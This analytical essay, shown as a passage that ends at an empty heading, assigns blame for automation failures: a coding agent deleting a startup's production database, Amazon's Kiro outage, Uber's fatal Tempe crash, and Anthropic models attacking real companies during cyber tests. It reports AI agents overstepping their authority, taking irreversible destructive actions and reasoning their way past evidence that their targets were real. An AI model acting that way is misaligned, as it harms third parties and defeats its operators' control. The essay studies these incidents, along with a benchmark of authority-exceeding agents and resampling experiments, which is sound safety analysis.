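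One of the written rules that the agent admitted breaking was also narrower than Crane suggests. It prohibited destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a cloud volume is not a git command, so the agent went against the rule's purpose but not its wording, and whoever wrote the rule did not cover this case. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment and reported no answer from either. Cursor could reasonably argue that a guardrail can't easily tell a dangerous web request from the thousands of harmless ones that coding agents send, but that would also be a reason to advertise the guardrail more cautiously.

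Anthropic's model exceeded its task, took a credential from an unrelated file and sent an irreversible command without finding out what the volume contained. Crane left the question of Anthropic's responsibility to a later post. In its defence, Anthropic sells a general model that other companies connect to their own tools, and it could not have known how Railway arranges volumes or what PocketOS kept in its files. But the model could still have looked up the volume or asked the user before going ahead, and either would have taken little effort.

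### Whether the model was incidental

One could argue that Anthropic is almost entirely blameless because the token's permissions caused the damage and the model was incidental. A careless employee, a faulty script or a thief with the same token could have deleted the same volume. Without the token, the agent's bad judgement would probably have led only to an error message.

This is true, but it shows only that the token was necessary for the loss. The agent's decision was necessary too. The token had been in the file for some time without causing harm, and the database would have survived if the agent had reported the credential mismatch and stopped. Someone could just as easily clear Railway by pointing to the agent's decision and ignoring the token.

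If permissions explained everything, different agents with the same permissions would overstep equally often. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing this. The researchers, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, collected 44 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its user's instructions. They turned these into 44 tasks and created 242 variations.

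Each task has an instruction, a definition of success and a list of actions that the user did not authorise. In one, the user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum but not post there. The researchers deliberately didn't use access controls to block the forbidden action, and they made sure the agent could finish the task without it. The agent could also ask a simulated user for guidance. Every agent could therefore do things it wasn't authorised to do, like the one at PocketOS.

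The team tested four models, each at low and high reasoning effort, in three harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and runs it as an agent, as Cursor does. They ran 286 tasks in each of the 24 configurations, for a total of 6,864 runs. Another model judged the results, and on a sample of 100 runs it agreed with a human 97% of the time on whether the agent had overstepped.

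Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% in the best configuration to 26.6% in the worst, even though all of them had the same tasks and access, so the model matters. The harness can matter too. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authority in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's, which suggests that a company like Cursor can influence the result even with a model it didn't train.

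Crane stressed that he had paid for the best model available, but across the 24 configurations, agents that finished more tasks were no less likely to overstep. More reasoning effort made almost no difference overall. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious instructions planted by an attacker (17.6%). The PocketOS agent faced an ordinary pressure, a credential mismatch. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs where the forbidden action would cause direct harm and 20.8% of runs where it would not, a difference that could be due to chance.

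Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. This doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping, because agents may ask more often in tasks where they would have behaved well anyway. The simulated user always refused unauthorised proposals, but a busy engineer might approve one without reading it.

Zhang and colleagues go too far in concluding that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one. They built the tasks from cases in which agents had already overstepped, so the rate in everyday work could be much lower. They also counted only the forbidden actions on each task's list, so they may have missed others. Neither problem undermines the comparison between configurations. But the study did not include Cursor or Claude Opus 4.6, so it can't show how likely this deletion was.

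The argument about permissions is sound as advice on prevention. Moving from the worst configuration to the best would reduce overstepping by about 60%. If the token had lacked the power to delete volumes, no model could have carried out this deletion without finding another token. But even in the best configuration, agents overstepped too often to be trusted with an irreversible command. The developer still bears some of the fault, though how much depends on how it is calculated.

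### Fault for a scope the product didn't show

Crane says he didn't know what his token could do. That excuses him only if he had no good reason to find out. Railway stated in its mid-2024 documentation that a personal token "will have access to all your resources" and told customers not to share it. Anyone who read that would have realised that the token gave access to more than domains, though perhaps not that it could delete a database immediately and permanently.

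But little prompted Crane to look. He wanted to manage domains, and the token let him do it. He thought of it as a token for domains, but Railway's ordinary tokens could not record or enforce that purpose. Crane says the screen where he made the token gave no warning, and Abdelwahab more or less concedes this.

Most of the fault for the hidden scope is Railway's. Railway knew what each type of token could do, and one sentence on that screen would have told every customer as they chose. Without it, each customer had to look for a risk they didn't suspect. Some of the fault is Crane's, because someone who hasn't checked what a token can do should store it as carefully as if it could do everything. That is a modest thing to expect of a software company's founder, especially when the company runs agents on the same files.

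Railway had also received a warning. Nearly a year before the deletion, a customer, bfkazmierczak, pointed out in *Feature Request*, a post on Railway's forum, that tokens allowed destructive actions, and asked for a way to switch those off. The post had no replies when a search engine stored the page in March 2026. It slightly weakens Crane's excuse, since an ordinary customer on Railway's hobby plan had worked out the danger, but it weakens Railway's position more. The post doesn't prove that anyone at the company read it, but Crane says customers had been asking for limited tokens for years, and a company that invites requests on its own forum can't easily claim it didn't know about them. The post also shows that someone could have identified the latent condition before the accident, as Reason requires.

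### What Railway changed

Within days, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API, and it now delays deleting backups too. These changes would have helped PocketOS a great deal, because Crane noticed the loss within ten minutes. They would help less if an agent deleted something that nobody looked at for a week, as with the hypothetical retailer's contracts.

Abdelwahab also promised another look at how customers create tokens. Railway's documentation has since become more explicit, and in *Access groups* the company now advises customers to treat a workspace token as equivalent to administrator access and to share it only with people they would make administrators. In October 2026, after an attacker broke into its systems, Railway invalidated every user session and token, as Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026) report in *Incident Report*. Any user token a customer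 had left in a file before then should no longer work, though Railway was responding to the attack, not to PocketOS.

The tokens themselves have changed less. In August 2026, a customer worried about agents deleting production data asked for a read-only token in dimau's *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*. The accepted answer was that Railway had none. It suggested using the connection service that Crane had criticised and giving the agent written instructions to ask before doing anything destructive. Abdelwahab says the service uses short-lived tokens, a fixed set of tools and only the projects the customer selects. PocketOS had also given its agent written rules, which the agent was able to quote after the incident.

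## Amazon and Uber: blaming the person nearest the failure

In the PocketOS case, four companies could blame one another. When an AI agent was involved in an interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, in December 2025, one company sold the agent, ran the cloud and employed the engineer involved. Amazon blamed "user error". A fatal crash in Arizona almost eight years earlier had raised the same problem with much more at stake. Months before the crash, Uber had decided to put only one person in each of its self-driving test cars. Prosecutors later charged the person in the car that crashed and nobody else.

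### Two accounts of one interruption

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon sells by subscription and also uses itself. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Kiro make changes to a live system in mid-December, and that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Engadget's summary of the report, *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, quotes a senior AWS employee who called this outage and another linked to AI tools "small but entirely foreseeable".

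Amazon published a rebuttal the next day and attributed the interruption to a misconfigured role. It said the role could have caused the same problem with any developer tool, or without one.

| | The Financial Times's sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's part | Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment | A "coincidence" that AI tools were involved |
| Cause | Engineers let the agent work without intervening | User error, in the form of a misconfigured role |
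| Length | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
| Extent | A system that customers use | One service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions |
| Other incidents | At least one more | The claim of a second event at AWS is "entirely false" |

The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Both sides agree that a service failed in December, that AI tools were involved and that the problem was small. The service was Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending. In CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, Amazon says the failure affected it in one of two regions in mainland China. A service like that can be down for 13 hours without many people noticing, and Amazon says no customer asked about the outage. The main disagreement is over the second outage, which public evidence can't settle.

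Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment, as TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* pointed out. A denial would have been the simplest rebuttal, so its absence suggests that Kiro may have deleted it, though companies often leave technical details out of such statements.

Amazon hasn't said who set the role or when. The role may have been months old, like the hypothetical retailer's, or created that morning. It is also unclear why nobody stopped the agent. Amazon told CRN that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts and that users configure what it may do. If so, either an engineer approved the step that caused the failure or someone had configured Kiro not to ask. An internal report on the cause exists, but TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* says Amazon never made it public. Google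 disclosed more after the UniSuper deletion, describing the tool, the blank field and the default.

### Whose error "user error" was

The phrase could refer to the mistake of giving a role too much access, of putting Kiro to work under that role, or of letting it proceed unchecked. In a fuller explanation quoted by Engadget, Amazon said the employee involved had "broader permissions than expected" and classed this as a problem of access control rather than of AI autonomy. That points to the role's access. But the engineer may not have known the permissions were so broad. If a colleague or an automated template set up the role, the "user" who made the error was not the person using Kiro.

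By "user", cloud companies normally mean a customer, and under their usual division of security work, the customer is responsible for mistakes with access roles. Here Amazon was also the customer, so the error was Amazon's whichever employee made it. Amazon's explanation mainly separates its staff from its product. Because Amazon sells Kiro, it has a commercial reason to attribute the failure to a human mistake, although that doesn't make its account false.

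Amazon is probably right that a person or script with the same role could have done the same damage. But the agent's decision still matters, as it did at PocketOS, and so does the choice of tool.

That choice was partly the company's. Engadget reports that Amazon's leadership set a goal of 80% weekly use and tracked adoption closely. The goal did not require engineers to leave the agent unsupervised, and nobody has shown that it influenced this engineer. Still, a company that wants most of its developers to use an agent every week should expect some of them to run it under roles that are too broad. The company can look for such roles before it starts promoting the agent, which no individual engineer can do.

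An engineer who let Kiro work unsupervised might well pass Reason's substitution test, because other developers might easily have done the same. James Andersen, an industry analyst, told TechTarget that developers under pressure to deliver faster end up giving AI "a bit too much latitude". The article also cites a SonarSource survey of 1,100 developers, in which only 48% always checked AI-generated code before committing it (adding it to a project's recorded code). However, SonarSource sells a tool for checking code, and reviewing code is different from supervising commands on a live system.

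After the interruption, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that the AI tools previously had the same permissions as a human operator, with no peer review required. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that "AI or not", there shouldn't be that much access without peer review.

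Only Amazon could have made this rule, which protects the system from any user, careful or careless. If one person's carelessness had been the whole explanation, Amazon would have had little reason to change the procedure for everyone. Still, adopting a safeguard after a failure doesn't prove that a company was negligent to lack it.

Amazon came closer to acknowledging this in March 2026, after several outages in its retail business. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI, that AI had not caused it, and that "our systems allowed" a team's user error "to have broader impact than it should have". Fortune (2026) adds that an internal document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but that the reference was gone by the time of the meeting the document was prepared for. The March wording is better than December's "user error" because it separates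 the error from the amount of damage it was able to do. The people who design and review access are responsible for how much damage a bad command can do, even if an engineer is responsible for the command itself.

### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. An experimental Uber system was driving, and the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the last few seconds before the crash.

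The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. Uber's software then kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object or a bicycle. Each time, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The software did not detect that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact.

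Uber had programmed the system to suppress hard braking for one second at that point, so that a false alarm would not cause a violent stop and the operator would have a chance to take control. The system didn't alert the operator when that second began. When it ended, the car sounded an alarm and planned only a gentle slowdown, because Uber's design allowed emergency braking only if it could prevent a crash altogether. Vasquez began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

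The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber had arranged for it to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies said that the two systems' radars might interfere with each other and that the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, in 20 variations of how Herzberg might have walked. The car missed her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but track tests by Thatcham Research in Britain also found that the standard car would avoid the collision or slow down substantially. The technical problem was real, but Uber could have solved it. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency, agreed with Volvo which system would have priority, and left Volvo's braking on.

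Uber had also removed the second operator from its test cars. Originally, one operator watched the road and the other made notes on a laptop. In September and October 2017, Uber replaced the laptop with a tablet and gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. Vasquez had begun her training as the note-taker, and Uber switched her to working alone on 25 October, nearly five months before the crash. Other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

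That left Uber dependent on one person's attention. Each car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. They still caught 18 operators breaking the company's ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had ever reviewed a recording of Vasquez, and Uber gave her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

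These decisions were latent conditions, and criticising them requires little hindsight. Uber knew from the 18 violations before the crash that operators were using their phones. It had also trained them to expect people to cross away from crosswalks, even though its software could not account for this.

### What the NTSB concluded

The active failure was Vasquez's. The NTSB analysed the car's interior video and found that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. On an earlier lap, she looked down for 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. In the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. Records from a streaming service show that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and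 prevent the crash.

The board therefore named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, because her personal phone was distracting her. It listed three contributing failures at Uber:

- inadequate procedures for assessing risk
- ineffective oversight of operators
- no adequate way of dealing with automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that usually works

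It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transportation department's weak oversight of testing. Elsewhere, the report describes the braking design and the loss of the second operator as decisions that increased the risk, but the formal statement of cause doesn't name either.

The NTSB states that it "does not assign fault or blame", so the order of that list should not be read as a ranking of blame. Its job is to prevent future accidents, and most of its recommendations concern regulators and the company. Federal law also bars the use of its reports as evidence in a civil suit for damages over the accident, so the most thorough public account of how several parties contributed to Herzberg's death could not be used to divide damages among them.

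### One person charged

Local prosecutors in Maricopa County had previously worked with Uber, so they passed the case to Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of neighbouring Yavapai County. In a letter of 4 March, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She gave no reasons and did not mention any individual manager or engineer. With Uber cleared, Maricopa no longer had a conflict of interest, so she returned the case and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have been able to see.

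In August 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. In *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*, her lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, asked the court to send the indictment back. Some of their argument overreaches. They wrote that her conduct "barely cracked NTSB's top ten concerns" because it was ninth and tenth in a numbered list of findings, but the list isn't ranked by importance, and the same report names her inattention as the probable cause. They also said the NTSB had found that Uber's negligence directly caused any inattention, whereas the board found that Uber's poor safety culture had helped create the conditions for it.

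Negligent homicide requires a gross departure from what a reasonable person would do in the same situation. Kratter and Morrison's better argument was that prosecutors had let the grand jury compare Vasquez with the driver of an ordinary car, when the right comparison was with someone else whose job was to watch an automated one. This is close to Reason's substitution test. The choice of comparison matters because an ordinary driver has to keep steering, which helps keep her attention on the road, while the operator of an automated car has almost nothing to do until she has to take control.

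The case never went to trial because Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence. The Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) sets three years' supervised probation from 28 July 2023. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that the prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, said at the hearing that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Albert Morrison, for the defence, replied that Uber had made a crash "not a question of if but when" by leaving her without a second employee.

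The two sides also disagreed about which screen Vasquez was watching. The defence said the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee. If that is right, some of the distraction came from her employer. But soon after the crash she told the NTSB that she was using the tablet, which the tablet's data contradicted. Her plea to endangerment doesn't settle the question.

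No civil court decided how much of the fault was Uber's either. Kratter and Morrison say the company settled with Herzberg's family ten days after the crash. They suspect that it wanted to keep evidence out of a lawsuit, but it might also have settled quickly because it expected to lose or wanted to compensate the family.

### The moral crumple zone

The front of a car is designed to crumple in a collision to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who protects a technology's reputation in a similar way. When a complex automated system fails, the nearest human takes the moral and legal blame despite having had little control over it. University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'* summarises her explanation that control over such systems is spread among many people, while our ideas of responsibility,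 and in practice our laws, still focus on individuals. Elish allows that this can happen without anyone intending it.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots had only minutes to work out what was happening from confusing instruments. They made serious errors, but they also had to take over from the automation at a very difficult moment.

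Her idea contains two claims, one about who gets blamed and another that this person had too little control to deserve it. One claim can be true without the other.

The first fits the Tempe crash well. Several decisions at Uber made Herzberg's death more likely, but prosecutors charged only the person in the driver's seat. Although Uber paid the family and closed its operation in Tempe, no court examined its decision to rely on a single operator.

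The second fits less well. Vasquez couldn't change the software, turn on Volvo's brakes while Uber's system was driving, or bring back her colleague. The system's only warning came 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late to help. Yet she had a brake pedal, a clear view of a lit road and at least two seconds to react. Her task was much simpler than that of the pilots of Flight 447. An operator paid to watch the road has a duty to watch it, and Brady was right to insist on that.

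The duty extends only as far as what a person can reasonably do. The NTSB concluded from decades of research that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and get worse as failures become rarer. It would therefore be harsh to convict an operator whose mind had wandered late in a quiet shift. But leaving a television show off during the drive is much easier than staying alert, and Vasquez knew that Uber prohibited phones. If the NTSB is right about the phone, she is to blame for breaking a rule she could have kept. She wasn't unusual, since Uber caught 18 of her colleagues, though nobody knows how many of the operators it didn't check were doing the same.

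Her duty also did not cancel Uber's. Uber had chosen to rely on one person's attention, the "one job" the prosecutor described, to make up for software that couldn't recognise a pedestrian crossing the road and brakes that would not fully engage. It had months to reconsider and several independent ways to prevent the crash, any of which might have worked even with Vasquez looking at a phone. On the NTSB's evidence, Uber's share of the fault was probably larger than hers. She was a crumple zone in that she took nearly all the public blame for a failure she shared with others, though the stronger sense of the term doesn't fit, because she had real control.

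Amazon's case is almost the reverse. Its explanation, "user error, not AI error", protects the technology as Elish describes. But Amazon didn't name the engineer, and there is no public sign that anyone was punished, so the engineer absorbed little of the blame. It is also unknown how much control the engineer had. Someone who switched off Kiro's requests for authorisation would have had a good deal, while someone who unknowingly inherited a role with broad permissions would have had much less.

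The same explanation could do more harm outside Amazon. If Kiro deleted another company's environment, the "user" would be a paying customer, and Amazon's point that users configure what Kiro may do would become an argument about who bears the loss. That argument would be reasonable if the customer had ignored a clear warning, but weaker if the customer's only protection was an employee approving commands all day. After approving a hundred harmless requests, a developer is likely to read the next one less carefully, much like an operator on her seventy-fourth trip around a familiar route.

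Uber and Amazon both responded by adding another person. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it again put two people in each car, along with a camera system that sounds a chime when the one in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds. Amazon added peer review, but its public statements describe no similar way to check that the reviewer is paying attention. A reviewer who approves access without reading the request would add a second name to the record but do very little to improve safety.

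## Anthropic's cyber tests: an open network and a revised explanation

Amazon has never published its record of what Kiro did, but Anthropic has published far more about four incidents in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems during security tests. A vendor, Irregular, had left the test environments connected to the internet, while Anthropic told the models they had no internet access. Anthropic first attributed the incidents mainly to a mistake in the set-up. Six weeks later, after experimenting on the records, it also blamed the models' behaviour.

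### Four incidents in seven runs

Before releasing a model, Anthropic measures how well it can attack computer systems, to learn what safeguards the model needs. Many of the tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to find a piece of information hidden in a fictional organisation's systems. Irregular, a security company, built some of them. Anthropic runs these tests without the filters that stop its released models from helping with attacks, because it wants to see everything the model can do. This is standard practice, but it means that outsiders' safety depends heavily on the test network being closed.

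In an assessment published on 9 September 2026, Anthropic described all four incidents.

| Model | What happened | How the model treated its target |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6, January 2026 | It took control of a third party's machine and read one person's personal information | As part of the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | It took data from a real company's service and, in at least one run, deleted a user's account | As a real company that was part of the exercise |
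| Claude Mythos 5 | It published harmful software, which 15 outside systems installed, and got into a security company's database | As simulated |
| Internal research model | It got into one company's systems | As simulated, until it recognised a real company and stopped |

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) carries a correction clarifying that, by Anthropic's account, the models didn't "escape", because the connection was already open.

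The January incident went unnoticed until August. Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own on 21 July. It began its review and halted its cyber tests on 23 July, and had found three incidents by the next day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the review covered 141,006 runs.

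In August, while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found runs that its earlier search had missed, including the January incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts from both training and testing. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

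The two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had noticed nothing, and without its review they might never have known there was anyone to blame.

### How the explanation changed

On 30 July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". In an alignment failure, the model itself behaves in a way its developer didn't intend. Anthropic attributed the open network to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular. It said the models had been told they had no internet access and so believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they found were simulated. It was also encouraged that the newest of the three models then known to be involved had stopped once it identified its target as real.

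This explanation, that the models mistakenly believed they were in a simulation, never fitted all the facts in the same post. Anthropic reported there that Opus 4.7 had recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real, and had carried on.

By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic was blaming a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. The September assessment calls these problems biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, which means being willing to do harm to finish a task. Anthropic also conceded that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". It had based those claims on the models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. The "confession" that Jer Crane got from his agent at PocketOS is weak evidence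 for the same reason, though that agent wrote its account after acting and Claude wrote its reasoning before.

Some of the evidence for bias comes from a test in which Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems, while the model had clearly labelled only about 1% that way during the incident. It wrote early on that publishing the software would be wrong if the internet were real, then argued itself out of the idea.

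The model's answers to later questions were also unstable. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect anyone real. The model admitted possible harm in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when told that the operators wouldn't read them. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead anyway, it usually withdrew the admission, and it stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time. Attempts to read the model's internal state weakly supported these results, but Anthropic considers them inconclusive. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was knowingly deceiving anyone.

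The revision moved blame towards Anthropic, because an open network involves both a laboratory and its vendor, while only Anthropic trained these models. A company has little reason to invent a finding that counts against it, so the revision deserves more trust than the July version. But the finding isn't entirely against Anthropic's interest. The company cites the incidents in support of a coordinated slowdown in AI development, which it already favoured, and says current training methods can probably fix the behaviour.

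### Rerunning the decisions

A method called resampling lets researchers come close to rerunning a language model's failure with one condition changed, to see whether it would still happen. Nobody can do this for Rafaela Vasquez's crash in Tempe, where the test would be to repeat the drive with a second operator in the car.

They cut off the record of a run just before an important action, change one thing in it, such as adding a notice that a system is private, and let the same model continue from there. They repeat this many times and compare how often the model takes the harmful step with how often it does so from the unaltered record. If the rate falls, what they changed probably matters to the decision. For reruns of several steps, another Claude model simulates the responses from outside systems so that the reruns don't harm anyone.

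| Model | What Anthropic added to the record | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Technical signs that the system was real | No clear change. At one point it noted far more often that the target might be real (88% against 11%), but still went ahead about 45% of the time |
| Mythos 5 | A flat statement that the machine was live on the public internet | It never uploaded the software by its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated one |
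| Mythos 5 | A reminder of which systems the exercise covered | It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came last, and 40% when it came three turns earlier |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was a real, established business | Almost no change: it acted against the company in 67% of reruns, against 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | It acted in 23% of reruns, almost always only to read |
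| Opus 4.7 | An instruction from the operator that access was prohibited | It stopped every time |

The two models had different problems. Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real, so more proof of that made no difference. Its original reasoning hardly addressed permission. It had assumed that it was allowed to attack, and it mostly stopped when the record contradicted that assumption.

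The July explanation predicts that evidence of a real internet should have reduced Mythos 5's attacks. The evidence changed what the model wrote but had little effect on what it did. Its belief did matter to some extent, since the flat statement blocked the original plan. But Mythos 5 apparently had to be certain that its target was real before it would stop, whereas a careful tester would have stopped when unsure.

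Resampling also weakened the most hopeful claim in the July post. The internal research model had stopped its attack by itself, but when Anthropic reran it from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It stopped in every rerun when the researchers started its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real. The real company's name therefore made some difference, but the original outcome was largely luck.

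Google has made a similar claim. *Gemini Hacked Three Companies in First Known Breakout by Google’s AI* (Willison, 2026) reports that Gemini got into three companies' systems in an Irregular test in May and that, according to Google, it ended each intrusion once it determined that the company was real. Stopping all three times is better evidence than stopping once, but the model had already broken in each time, and without reruns it is hard to know how reliably it would stop.

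These experiments have limits. A rerun starts from a record that contains the model's own earlier steps, so it partly measures the model's tendency to continue what it has started. Anthropic found that tendency to be strong, as the fading effect of the reminder shows. The starting points also come from runs that went badly, so the 45% figure doesn't estimate how often a fresh test would go wrong. Because other models did much of the grading, Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single rate.

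### Other models in the same position

The same method allows a fairly literal version of James Reason's substitution test. Anthropic gave other Claude models the record up to the point where Mythos 5 committed itself to publishing the software. Mythos 5 held back on its next turn about 23% of the time, while the others held back between 53% and 100% of the time, so Mythos 5 fails the test. The internal research model does better, because at the point where it began attacking its target's neighbours, Opus 4.7 and the newer Opus 5 nearly always went ahead too.

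A substitute model that takes over halfway inherits choices it might never have made, so Anthropic also built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems, and ran the models through them from the start. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

These rates are probably higher than in an ordinary test, because an automated examiner was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model also treated something about the situation as fake, and this time it was right. The comparison between models is more useful because they all faced the same kind of exercise. The gap of about 50 percentage points must therefore come mostly from differences between the models. Zhang and colleagues found something similar on a smaller scale when they gave different agents the same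 access.

In tests separate from Anthropic's own, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran Mythos 5 on a network connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test's scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI says it found no harm. It had connected the network deliberately, so a vendor's error can't explain what the model did there.

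### What a closed network would have prevented

Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. This is almost certainly right, because even a reckless model can't damage an outside system it can't reach.

But the damage also required reckless conduct by the models. On the same open network, a model that stopped when its target looked real, or when it had no evidence of permission, would have done little or no harm. Most runs ended without an incident. Removing either the open connection or the reckless conduct would have prevented the damage, as with the token and the agent at PocketOS.

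Anthropic calls the configuration error the "proximate cause", which is a little misleading because the term ordinarily means the cause closest to the harm, and that was the model's attack. In Reason's terms, the open connection was a latent condition and the attack was the active failure.

Some incidents also depended on a further mistake. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that it couldn't finish and tried to end the task, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the harness. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run and looked for other machines between attempts. The internal research model lost its target because someone had set the target machine to shut down after 24 hours. When Anthropic reran that model with permission to abandon a broken task, the model did so every time within four turns of finding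 the target gone.

In OpenAI's July 2026 incident, by contrast, agents breached an environment that really was sealed, then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's report on the case, reposted by beSpacific (2026), mentions earlier incidents in training that METR did not investigate.

A closed network is therefore the best single protection, but a lab can't rely on it alone if the model inside may be able to open it.

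### Irregular's account and METR's inquiry

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in mid-August, accepts that internet access was "unintentionally made available". It concentrates on the exercise in which Opus 4.7 attacked a real company. Irregular's engineers had invented a company name that matched a real web address, and their check failed to catch this because of "human oversight". Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

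Irregular's account has gaps. Irregular traces the problem to "a single evaluation scenario", whereas Anthropic says each of its first three incidents arose in a different one. Irregular also says the model's instructions gave the target's internal addresses, while Anthropic says none of the prompts set out which systems were in scope. Those last two statements can both be true, because instructions can give a target's addresses without ruling out other systems.

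The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who objects that Irregular gives three causes for the matching name: a failed check, an obscure website, and the chance that someone registers a new address later. He argues that only one can be the real cause. The first two could both be true, since a quick check is more likely to miss an obscure site, but he is right that the third calls for a different remedy. The article also says that Irregular's post doesn't mention whether anyone notified the victims, but the post, at least as it now stands, says the company made sure they were notified.

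Irregular had not said publicly how many incidents there were in total. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said at a conference on 3 November that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that the company fixed this the same day. Anthropic's incidents began in January and the problem was discovered in July, so at least part of the environment had probably been open for about six months by then.

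METR's findings would carry more weight than either company's account, but METR appears not to have published any on these four incidents by early December 2026. Its agreement with Anthropic gives it access to transcripts and employees, who may share confidential information. The first term is eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. According to The Decoder, METR thinks such investigations should examine what "motives" drove a model's misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them. That would test Anthropic's account of its models more directly than Irregular's account of its network.

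METR published a different review in October, which readers could easily mistake for the inquiry. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, and they describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication but asked for no redactions.

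### Duties of the vendor and the laboratory

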